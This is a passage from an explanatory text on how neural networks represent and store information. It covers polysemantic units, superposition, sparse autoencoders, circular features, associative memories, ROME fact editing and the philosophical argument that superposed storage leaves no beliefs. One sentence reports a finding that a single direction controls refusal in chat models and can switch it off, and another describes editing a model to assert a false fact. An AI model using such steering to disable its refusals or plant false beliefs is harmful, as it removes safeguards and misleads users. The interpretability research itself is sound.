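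Bowers explains selective units by the "superposition catastrophe", the same kind of ambiguity as in Hinton and colleagues' two-dot example. If four words have the patterns 1100, 0011, 1010 and 0101, the first two together turn on the same four units as the last two. Using one unit per word removes the ambiguity. This is a good reason for a network to learn selective units when it has to keep several items active at once, but it can't be the only reason, because Bowers also cites selective units in deep networks that receive one item at a time.

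Some of Bowers's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Part of it comes from activation maximisation, in which a program starts with random noise and alters it step by step until the image excites a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Most of the interpretable images he mentions came from output units, which are selective by design because training assigns each one its own class. Hidden units give less consistent results. Freiesleben reproduces three images that Chris Olah and colleagues generated for one unit from slightly different starting points and objectives. People may see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies in them, so a researcher who had run the program only once might have labelled the unit a cat unit.

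Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. David Bau later wrote in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024) that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts, but many others don't map clearly to any.

### From neurons to directions

If a unit mixes several features, a weighted combination of units might separate them. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested whether such combinations are easier for people to understand. They chose 80 neurons from a ResNet trained on photographs. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and found ten directions whose weighted sums approximated the layer's activation patterns on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

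Participants then saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction, and nine that barely did. They had to pick which of two further images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would give 50 per cent. People were right 83.5 per cent of the time for directions and 78.8 per cent for neurons. Some trials were too easy because participants could succeed just by noticing, for example, that only one set of images showed monkeys. In a second experiment, Colin and colleagues matched the classes of the two sets as closely as they could. People were then right 85.1 per cent of the time for directions and 76.2 per cent for neurons, but the increase in the gap was not statistically significant. The advantage of directions was greatest in the deepest layers.

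Colin and colleagues also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured how far the score for the image's class dropped. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest block of layers. This is partly expected, because each of the ten directions accounts for a good share of the layer's activity, while a neuron is one of many. The task measured whether images look alike, which Colin and colleagues call a loose proxy for interpretability. Still, both results favour directions over neurons, at least in this network.

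The linear representation hypothesis makes directions the general rule. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state it as follows. Let h(x) be the activation pattern that an input x produces in a layer with m units. Let ρ_1(x), …, ρ_d(x) be the values of d properties of the input, such as whether it mentions a dog or is written in French. The hypothesis holds for these properties if there are fixed directions w_1, …, w_d such that

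h(x) ≈ Σ_j ρ_j(x) w_j.

Each feature adds the same vector to the pattern whatever other features are present, and a feature that is twice as strong adds a vector twice as long.

The pet classifier satisfies this exactly. Its pattern (s + t, s − t) equals s(1, 1) + t(1, −1), so the direction for species is (1, 1) and the direction for setting is (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, yet each unit responds to both features.

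Rotation explains how this can happen without losing information. Suppose two features have the values 3 and 1, and each has its own unit, so that the pattern is (3, 1). If both feature directions rotate by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the pattern becomes about (1.41, 2.83). Each unit is now polysemantic, because its activation depends on both features. Multiplying each activation by the matching entry of a feature's direction and adding the results gives that feature's value. The first feature gives 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83, which is 3, and the second gives 1, so the features are as separate as before.

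There is reason to expect a network's features to line up with its units when each unit's activation passes through its own nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the activation pattern before applying such a function changes the result, so the units' axes are not interchangeable with other directions. Transformers apply no such function unit by unit to the residual stream itself, so there is less reason to expect its individual numbers to mean anything. Network Dissection's rotation test is therefore the right kind of evidence for neurons as units. If a concept matches single units better than it matches rotated mixtures of them, the axes matter.

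Even when a feature has a direction, the direction used to write it into the pattern can differ from the one used to read it out. Suppose the pattern is (f_1 + f_2, f_2), so that the first feature has the direction (1, 0) and the second has (1, 1). Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers f_1, so the direction for reading it out is (1, −1). But adding (1, −1) to the pattern would raise the first feature by 2 and lower the second by 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the same difference with sentences that begin "The keys on the table". One can look for a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether the subject is plural, or for a vector that makes "are" more likely than "is" when added to the pattern. The weights and the vector match only in a suitable geometry.

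The same direction sometimes both predicts a behavior and controls it. Levine cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several publicly released chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. If directions are the units, we would expect predictable, graded effects like this in many different contexts.

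### More features than dimensions

In m dimensions there can be at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network could represent more than m features by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This arrangement, called superposition, makes units polysemantic in a way that rotation cannot undo.

Five features in a layer with two units can have directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and have an overlap of −0.81. If neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the pattern is w_1 + w_2. Reading feature 1 then gives 1 + 0.31 = 1.31 instead of 1, and the extra 0.31 is interference from feature 2.

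Feature 2 also gives 1.31. The three inactive features give −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zeros, so the active features can still be identified. But if features 1 and 3 are active instead, each of them gives only 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them, gives 0.62. Because w_1 + w_3 equals 0.62 times w_2, no decoder could distinguish this pattern from a weak instance of feature 2 alone. When all five features are equally active, their vectors cancel out, leaving the same pattern as when none is active.

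No other arrangement would remove the interference. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of d(d − m)/m on the sum of the squared overlaps between d directions of length 1 in m dimensions. For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 7.5, and the pentagon attains it.

Superposition is useful because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input. For example, two features can share a single dimension as h = f_1 − f_2, where each is present independently with probability p. A positive h then indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. Mistakes occur only when both are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². If p is 0.01, a ReLU decoder recovers about 99 per cent of the variance in each feature. A linear decoder, which can only multiply h by a constant and add another constant, recovers at most half, however rare the features are. Shi and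 colleagues conclude that a low score on a linear probe does not show that a feature is absent from the representation.

The number of directions a layer can hold with all their overlaps below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) worked out how many features can be active at once before the network confuses them. In their model, each feature is either on or off, and the decoder reads it along its own direction, adds a constant (usually small and negative), and applies a ReLU. Decoding succeeds if exactly the features that are on come out above zero.

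When many directions are spread as evenly as possible in m dimensions, each pair overlaps by roughly 1/√m in size. If k features are on, the reading of any feature includes interference from about k such overlaps. Overlaps of mixed sign mostly cancel, leaving an error of about √(k/m), but overlaps of the same sign add up to k/√m. With 4,096 dimensions and 50 active features, the error is about 0.11 when the signs are mixed, which is small enough for the negative constant to remove. When the signs are all the same, the error is 0.78, which could easily make an absent feature appear present.

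This is why Ivanitskiy and colleagues obtain two different limits. If features turn on independently at random, decoding works with high probability for up to about m/log d active features, ignoring constant factors. If it has to work for every possible combination, the limit is about √m. Neither limit applies directly to a language model, because features in real inputs are not independent (a text that mentions a bridge is more likely to mention a river). But the theory explains how a layer could represent far more features than it has dimensions. It also explains why inputs should be harder to decode when they have unusually many features or combinations of features whose overlaps add up.

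Levine reports that Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of sparse features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks learned such arrangements, with feature directions forming opposite pairs, triangles or pentagons depending on how rare and how important the features were.

### Two ways of being distributed

So far, distributed patterns have seemed to offer both generalisation, as from chimpanzees to gorillas, and room for many more items than units. Chris Olah, who worked on the toy models at the AI company Anthropic, argues in *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) that these advantages come from different kinds of code. He uses examples that Thorpe devised in 1989 for neuroscience.

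Suppose a network has to represent objects that each have one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code needs 16 units, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, and represents a green square by turning on "green" and "square". A dense code needs four, because four on-off units have 16 patterns, enough to arbitrarily assign a different one to each coloured shape.

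The compositional code generalises, so anything the next layer learns about green from squares also applies to green circles. The dense code can represent more unrelated objects, but its patterns for green things need not have anything in common, so a linear probe generally cannot pick out "green". However, the compositional code limits what a later unit can compute. No single weighted sum can respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles, because both pairs contain the same four properties and must therefore have the same total score. A later unit can make this distinction if the code is local.

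Olah argues that there is a tradeoff between composition and superposition because both draw on the same limited set of patterns. Twenty on-off units have 2²⁰ patterns, a little over a million. That is enough for only 20 features if they can occur in any combination, but for about a million items if only one is ever present at a time. Sparse features fall in between. If at most two are active at once, there are enough patterns for 1,447 features, though a network might need a complicated decoder to use them all. Thorpe's fourth code mixes composition and superposition. For example, units A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square. The combinations have clear meanings even though no single unit does, and they can still be combined with each other.

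The local code also shows that probes can mislead when used to find the units of representation. A probe for "red" works perfectly on this code by adding up the units for all red objects, although the code has no separate feature for red.

### Sparse autoencoders

The theory of superposition starts with known feature directions, but someone examining a trained network has only the activation patterns and must infer the directions from them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network trained to do this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

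The researchers first record many activation patterns and choose how many candidate features to look for, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. To keep these candidates apart from whatever features the network really has, researchers often call them latents. An encoder then computes an activation for each latent from the pattern h:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · h + b_i).

Here e_i is the direction along which the encoder reads latent i, and b_i is a constant that can keep the latent off when the evidence is weak. A decoder tries to rebuild the pattern by adding up the latents' own directions w_i, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant vector c:

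ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i w_i.

The list of directions w_i is the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i f_i ‖w_i‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in the latents, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of w_i because training could otherwise shrink the activations and lengthen the directions to match, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

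Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the active latents together accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the patterns. Many latents had a recognisable meaning. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on patterns from text. Changing a latent's activation could also change the model's output in a way that fitted the interpretation of that latent. This is better evidence than that in Network Dissection, because it covers how the directions affect the output as well as when they are active.

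The latents may not be the network's own units. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts tended to need a larger dictionary before they got a latent. About 2 per cent of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million live latents from the same layer of the same model, so the dictionaries don't give a single count of its features.

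A larger dictionary might only add rarer features. It would be more troubling if dictionary size changed what counts as one feature, and the sparsity penalty gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a network represents red and square along perpendicular directions of length 1. Describing a red square with two latents adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while using one latent that points along the diagonal adds only √2, or about 1.41. If red squares are common and the dictionary has room, the penalty favors giving them a separate latent, even though the network represents them by combining two directions.

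*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several related, known failures of sparse autoencoders. In splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace a single latent from a smaller one. In absorption, a specific latent takes over some of the cases a general one would cover, so a latent for dogs might stay off for poodles. Some latents are near duplicates, and training again from a different random start can produce different latents. Shi and colleagues cite a further result that is a reason for caution about good scores. Autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

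Levine explains that a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scaling of its directions, if the patterns are exactly sparse and the combinations of active features are varied enough. Network features tend to occur together, which violates the second condition. For now, a latent is best regarded as a hypothesis about a unit. The hypothesis gains support if the same direction appears in dictionaries of different sizes and from different random starts, and if changing it has the effect expected from its description.

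### Circles, curves, clusters and polytopes

Superposition and sparse autoencoders both assume that a feature is a direction. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention recent work that found interpretable features with a more complicated geometry. For example, a language model might place the seven days of the week at equal intervals on a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. The cosine and sine of a day's angle could be treated as two linear features, but neither is much use alone. A cosine of 0.62 could mean Tuesday or Sunday. The natural unit is the plane that contains the circle, which is a two-dimensional subspace.

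Networks learn circular codes for some tasks. Levine describes a small transformer that researchers trained to add whole numbers modulo p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. It learned what they call a clock algorithm, which represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. Because a full turn returns to the starting position, the final angle gives the remainder without a separate division. On an ordinary clock, where p is 12, nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five hours is a turn of 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

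A sparse autoencoder could easily miss such a structure. If it gives each weekday its own latent, only one latent is active per day, which keeps the sparsity penalty low, and each latent has a clear meaning. The circle then appears only in how the seven directions are arranged. To show that the network uses the circle, a researcher could rotate the pattern within the plane by 51.4 degrees and check whether the model's answer moves forward by one day, whichever day it started from, since there would be no reason to expect this shift if the seven directions were independent.

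A circle is a simple manifold, which is a smooth curve or surface that may bend through many dimensions. Hue may plausibly lie on a manifold too, since the arrangement of hues in Townsend's networks closely matched the Munsell system. If it does, a point halfway along the curve from red to green should act like an intermediate colour, such as yellow. A point halfway along the straight line between red and green should fall outside the region the network normally uses and have less predictable effects. If red and green are instead separate linear features, the midpoint of the line should act like a weaker mixture of the two.

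The unit could also be a cluster of patterns, as Shea proposed. If so, moving a pattern within the cluster should make little difference to later layers, while moving it across the boundary should change the outcome sharply. If the unit is a direction, moving a pattern along it should have graded effects. Townsend's small face networks fit Shea's proposal, but that evidence only concerns where the patterns lie. Testing the proposal would require moving the patterns and measuring the effect on later layers.

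Regions can also be defined by the network's computation. A ReLU unit is either off or passes on its input unchanged. As long as no unit switches on or off, a network built from such units computes a fixed linear function plus a constant. The inputs or activation patterns that turn on the same units form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises by 0.4 when x goes from 0.2 to 0.6, but an equal step in the next region, from 1.2 to 1.6, does not change it.

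If polytopes are the right units, adding a direction should have a constant effect within a region and a different effect across its borders, and inputs that the network treats alike should fall in the same region or neighbouring ones. In networks made only of ReLU units, the first prediction is true by construction, so only the second can provide evidence that the regions carry meaning. A layer of n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active units, so researchers would have to group the regions before using them to explain the network. In many transformers, attention and smoother activation functions also make the borders inexact.

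Neurons, directions, subspaces and regions are all candidates for vehicles that have their own content. *Relational Composition* (2024) raises the possibility that some vectors have none. A network might mark two items as belonging together by attaching the same arbitrary "ID" vector to both. The vector would have a clear function, but a search for meaningful directions could miss it because it corresponds to nothing in the input or output.

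## How information is taken in and stored

Neurons, directions, subspaces and regions are different ways of dividing up activation patterns, and all of them take the patterns as given. A pattern depends on the current input and on the weights, so a network can hold information in two quite different ways. Both matter when a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", an example that Budding (2025) uses in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*

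### From a token to a pattern in context

Before the model receives the sentence, a separate program called the tokenizer replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. If "Tower" is a single token, its number amounts to a local representation, equivalent to a set of units with one for every token, in which only the "Tower" unit is on. The model uses the number to pick out one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, and from this point on the representation of the word is distributed. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 768 numbers, or about 38.6 million numbers. Training adjusts the rows along with the other weights, and tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows.

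The embedding row for "Tower" is the same whether the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower or the Tokyo Tower, so the difference has to come from attention. Suppose, for simplicity, that patterns have only three numbers and that "Tower" starts as (2, 0, 0). After "Eiffel", an attention layer adds that position's vector, (0, 1, 0), with a weight of 0.9, and the pattern at "Tower" becomes (2, 0.9, 0). After "Tokyo", it adds (0, 0, 1) with the same weight, and the pattern becomes (2, 0, 0.9). In a real model, many such additions overlap in the same few hundred or few thousand numbers.

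Most language models attend only to earlier positions, so a later word cannot change the activation pattern at an earlier one. In "the bank of the river", the pattern at "bank" remains ambiguous, and the model can combine "bank" with "river" only from "river" onwards. The model's representation of the riverbank may therefore be at "river" or a later word instead of at "bank".

### Less information, easier to read

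The visual system cannot add information to the signals from the retina, and the same limit applies to a network's layers. If two inputs produce the same patterns in layer 3, they also produce the same patterns in layer 4, and no later layer can distinguish them. Let X be the input and h_l the patterns at all positions in layer l. Then

I(X; h_(l+1)) ≤ I(X; h_l),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The limit applies to all positions taken together. A single position can gain information about the input, as "Tower" did from "Eiffel", because that information was already present at another position.

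Later layers can still put the information into a more usable format. Suppose a network must compute whether two on-off units, a and b, differ. A single weighted sum of a and b cannot do this, for the same reason that it cannot pick out black circles and white triangles in a compositional code. But suppose the next layer passes on a and b and adds a third unit, c = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both are on. Then a + b − 2c is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they don't. The network computes c from a and b, so c adds no information, but it allows a single unit to compute whether they differ.

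Townsend cites work by Naftali Tishby and colleagues in which hidden layers lost information about the input during training and gained information about the correct output. This is compatible with the limit because the limit applies between the layers of one network at one moment, while training changes the weights. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that the loss depended largely on the activation function and mostly did not occur with ReLU units, so it is not a general law of learning.

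The prompt identifies the tower but does not mention "Paris", so the connection to the city comes from the weights.

### What fades and what lasts

Activation patterns last only as long as the computation that uses them. According to Townsend, they explicitly encode the currently active information, while the lasting knowledge that turns inputs into suitable outputs is implicit in the weights.

Language models also have a store that lasts for the length of a text. At each position, every attention layer computes a key, which later positions use to score that position's relevance, and a value, which is the information they can take from it. A program running the model normally saves these vectors in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with keys and values of 768 numbers each, so the cache grows by 18,432 numbers per token. After a thousand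 tokens it contains about 18 million numbers, compared with about 124 million weights in the model. Clearing the cache erases everything in it, including any facts the user supplied.

The cache stores separate entries for each position, so an engineer can delete the entries for one sentence, although those for later positions may already contain some of its content. The weights have no separate entries of this kind. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* quotes the philosopher Tim van Gelder's definition of superposition, under which two items are superposed if the same resources represent both. In superposed storage, those resources are the weights. Van Gelder adds that superposition is a matter of degree, which matters for whether a network stores separate facts.

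### Several associations in one matrix

The linear associator is the simplest network with superposed storage. It has input units, output units and a matrix of weights W between them. To associate a key vector k with a value vector v, one adds the outer product v kᵀ to the matrix, which means adding v_i k_j to the weight from input j to output i. After several associations,

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ.

To recall a value, one applies W to its key. If all the keys have length 1, the result for key k_j is

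W k_j = v_j + Σ_(i≠j) (k_i · k_j) v_i.

The first term is the correct value. The remaining terms are interference from the other associations, each of which contributes in proportion to the overlap between its key and the key in use.

Let the first two keys be k₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and k₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2, with the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). The overlap k₁ · k₂ is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1)/4, or 0, so there is no interference. The matrix is

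W = [ 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 ; 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Applied to k₁ it gives exactly (1, 0), and applied to k₂ exactly (0, 1).

Now store a third value, (1, 1), under k₃ = (1, 1, 1, −1)/2. This key has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the others. Recall from k₁ becomes

(1, 0) + 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5),

and k₂ returns (0.5, 1.5). The new association is wrong too, because k₃ picks up half of each old value and returns (1.5, 1.5). The matrix is now [ 1, 1, 1, 0 ; 1, 0, 1, −1 ]. Nothing in these eight numbers reveals that they came from three associations, and two associations with different keys could have produced the same matrix.

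One can add the third association without any of this damage by storing only the missing part of its value, along a direction that the old keys do not use. The original matrix already returns (0.5, 0.5) for k₃, so another (0.5, 0.5) is missing. Removing k₃'s overlap with k₁ and k₂ leaves u = (0, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which is orthogonal to both. Since u · k₃ is 0.5, adding (1, 1) uᵀ to the original matrix supplies the missing (0.5, 0.5), and all three keys then return the right values. This works only while there are unused directions. With four inputs there is room for one more key, and a fifth would have to be a combination of the other four, so its value would already be fixed.

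A linear layer trained by gradient descent stores information much as the linear associator does. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) shows that any such layer can be written as a function of its training examples. Each training step adds to the weights an outer product of an error signal and the layer's input at that step. The final weights are therefore the starting weights plus a sum of associations, and the layer's response to a new input depends on how much that input overlaps with each earlier one.

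The same form can store which words follow which. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified transformer by Bietti and colleagues with the matrix

W = Σ_v Σ_u log π(u | v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ.

Here w_E(v) is the embedding of token v, w_U(u) is the output direction for token u, and π(u | v) is the probability that u comes next after v. Embeddings in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so applying W to the embedding of "San" returns mainly the directions for possible next tokens, each multiplied by its log probability. People wrote this matrix by hand, so it proves that a transformer could store word statistics this way, but it doesn't show whether trained models do.

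### Hopfield networks

A linear associator needs a separate key for each value. In a network that John Hopfield described in 1982, each stored pattern serves as its own key, and part of a pattern is enough to recall the whole. The network has N units with values of 1 or −1, all connected to one another. To store patterns p¹, …, pᴾ, one sets the weights to

w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ p_iᵘ p_jᵘ, with w_ii = 0,

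where μ, written as u in the superscripts, runs over the patterns. Two units that usually agree get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. For recall, the network updates one unit at a time by the rule

s_i ← sign(Σ_j w_ij s_j).

Suppose a network of four units has stored only (1, −1, 1, −1) and starts from (1, −1, 1, 1), with the last unit wrong. The weights from the other three units to the last are −1/4, 1/4 and −1/4, and their total influence is −3/4, so the last unit switches to −1 and the others stay the same. With symmetric weights, updates of this kind never increase the quantity −½ Σ w_ij s_i s_j, which Hopfield called the energy, so the network always settles. It may settle on a pattern that was not stored, because each stored pattern with every sign flipped is also stable, as are some mixtures of patterns.

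Interference between patterns limits how many the network can store. For random patterns in a large network, the limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Just below the limit, the network recalls patterns with one or two per cent of their units wrong. Above it, recall fails completely. At the limit, a network of 1,000 units stores roughly 138,000 bits in 499,500 different weights, or about 0.28 bits per weight.

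In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues described a variant of the Hopfield network whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and whose update rule is the attention operation of a transformer. It achieves this capacity by storing each pattern as a separate vector and comparing the current state with all of them, as a transformer does with its attention cache. Because the patterns are no longer superposed, memory use grows with each one added.

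### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

In a transformer, two-thirds or so of the weights outside the embeddings typically belong to the feed-forward layers, so these are a natural place to look for stored facts. A feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = Σ_i f(k_i · x + b_i) v_i,

apart from a constant vector. Each hidden unit i has incoming weights k_i, a constant b_i and outgoing weights v_i. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), by Mor Geva and colleagues, points out that this is almost the formula for an older kind of neural memory, which differs only in that it scales the activations to add up to 1. On this reading, the number of hidden units is the number of memories. According to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), there are typically four times as many hidden units as there are numbers in the residual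 stream. That makes 3,072 memories per layer in the smallest GPT-2.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key detects one or more patterns in the text so far, and that its value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow. They tested what the keys detect by running training examples through the trained model and looking at which examples activated each key. Budding reports that the keys seemed to correlate with recognisable patterns, such as television series, ranges of time and the word "press".

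The nonlinear function f makes the memory less prone to interference than a linear associator. In the three-number example, the patterns for the Eiffel Tower and the Tokyo Tower, (2, 0.9, 0) and (2, 0, 0.9), have a cosine of 0.83, so a linear memory would confuse them badly. A hidden unit with the key (0, 1, 0) and the constant −0.5 outputs ReLU(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.4 for the Eiffel Tower and ReLU(0 − 0.5) = 0 for the Tokyo Tower. If the unit's value vector favours "Paris", the unit contributes to that answer only for the Eiffel Tower.

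If a hidden unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to a set of patterns rather than just one, its memory does not belong to any one fact, and the model has to combine many values to arrive at an answer. Another way to read the same layer is to take the activation pattern of all its hidden units as a single key and the outgoing weights as one linear associator. The unit of storage is then a distributed pattern, whereas Geva and colleagues take it to be a neuron. The best-known method of editing facts relies on the distributed reading.

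### Editing one fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues published this method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first tried to find where a model recalls a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activation patterns. Then they ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which made the model lose the answer, "Seattle". Finally, they restored the saved pattern at one position in one layer at a time and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the model had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, which suggests that the model retrieves information about the Space Needle there.

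To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues take the pattern k* of hidden units in one such layer at the end of the subject, and search for an output v* that would make the model give the new answer. They then change the outgoing weights W to

W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ / (u · k*), with u = C⁻¹ k*.

The matrix C records how strongly the keys from a large sample of ordinary text use each direction, and multiplying by its inverse turns u away from the heavily used directions. This is the same idea as storing k₃ along an unused direction in the linear associator. The change is a single outer product, so it has rank one, but it usually alters every weight in the edited matrix a little.

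Budding describes an edit of this kind that changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin in a model's output. The model's responses to related prompts also changed to fit that location, for example by including the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. An edit that changed only the reply to one prompt would not have had this effect.

Later work found more side effects and less success. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 5,000 edits for their logical consequences. If an edit gives someone a new brother, it should also change the answer to a question about that brother's sister. Editing methods often missed such consequences, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2024) found, in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, that even a single ROME edit can occasionally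 ruin a model's general abilities. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), they argued that earlier evaluations had greatly overstated success, partly by supplying the model with the correct beginning of the answer while it was answering. Under realistic conditions, the average success rate fell from 96.8 to 38.5 per cent.

Such damage is unsurprising if the layer acts as a linear associator. A layer with 6,400 hidden units, as in the largest GPT-2, has at most 6,400 independent directions for keys, and a model learns far more than 6,400 facts. An edit can preserve the layer's output for the keys in a sample of text, but it will change the output for some keys outside the sample, and repeated edits leave fewer directions free. AlphaEdit, a method from 2024, confines each change to directions that the sampled keys hardly use. This reduces the damage from repeated edits but cannot protect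 keys outside the sample.

It is also doubtful that locating a fact in a network helps to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring the saved pattern recovered the answer were not reliably the best ones to edit, and that edits often worked well in other layers. The choice of layer predicted an edit's success much better than the tracing results for the fact did. These findings count against tracing, but not against every way of locating facts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Phillip Guo and colleagues separated the components that look up a fact from those that turn it into an answer. Edits to the lookup components carried over better to differently worded questions and were harder to undo with further training.

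### How much the weights can store

Estimating how much a model can store requires data whose information content is known in advance. With ordinary text, it is hard to separate what the model has stored about a passage from what it could have predicted from the general patterns of the language it has learned.

In *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of invented people, drawing birthplaces, employers and other details at random from fixed lists. If there are 256 equally likely birthplaces, each person's birthplace carries 8 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many bits a trained model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the correct details. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter (a number set in training, usually a weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Storing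 each trained weight in 8 bits instead of 16 hardly reduced these amounts.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences of tokens, which have no structure to generalise from. A token chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries 11 bits, so a sequence of 64 contains 704 bits. If that sequence can be encoded in 200 bits using a trained model's probabilities, the model has stored the other 504. As the training data grew, the total stored by each model levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32 bits per parameter instead of 16 raised this only slightly, from 3.51 to 3.83.

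The two figures measure different things and needn't agree, since recalling a birthplace in response to a name requires more organisation than continuing a random sequence. Taken at face value, they imply that a model with 7 billion parameters can store between 14 and 25 billion bits, or roughly 2 to 3 gigabytes. That is several times more per weight than a Hopfield network stores, but far less than the 16 bits each weight takes up in a computer. Both figures are totals for a whole model and don't show which weights store which bits, so they are compatible with either complete superposition or a separate place for every fact.

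### The argument that superposed storage leaves no beliefs

A network that stores many facts in the same weights may not store any of them as a distinct item. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that networks of this kind have nothing that could count as a belief. They conclude only that if such networks are the right models of human memory, then beliefs do not exist.

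Ramsey, Stich and Garon start from a set of everyday assumptions about beliefs, which they call propositional modularity. Beliefs have meanings, they have effects, and they are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also be active on one occasion and idle on another. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler's alibi is a lie. We assume there is a fact about which belief led him to that conclusion, even if he has held both for years.

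Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases in total. After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one, and it correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training data. Because every judgement drew on many of the weights, and every weight helped to encode many statements, they conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one statement played a part in its judgement of another.

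Next, Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B on the same 16 statements plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra statement. Any number of other networks could store "Dogs have fur" equally well without sharing any feature describable in terms of units and weights. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a genuine kind, about which one can make general predictions. Ramsey and colleagues argue that the corresponding networks, described in terms of their weights, do not form such a kind.

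Ramsey and colleagues consider the suggestion that a belief is the activation pattern that a statement produces, which for "Dogs have fur" in Network A was (21, 75, 73, 12). But the pattern exists only while the network processes the statement, and people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. Another suggestion is that the belief is the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues reply that the same weights underlie all of them, so one cannot be active while another is idle. They concede that a hidden, functionally discrete code would seriously undermine their argument, though they see no reason to expect one.

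### Replies to the argument

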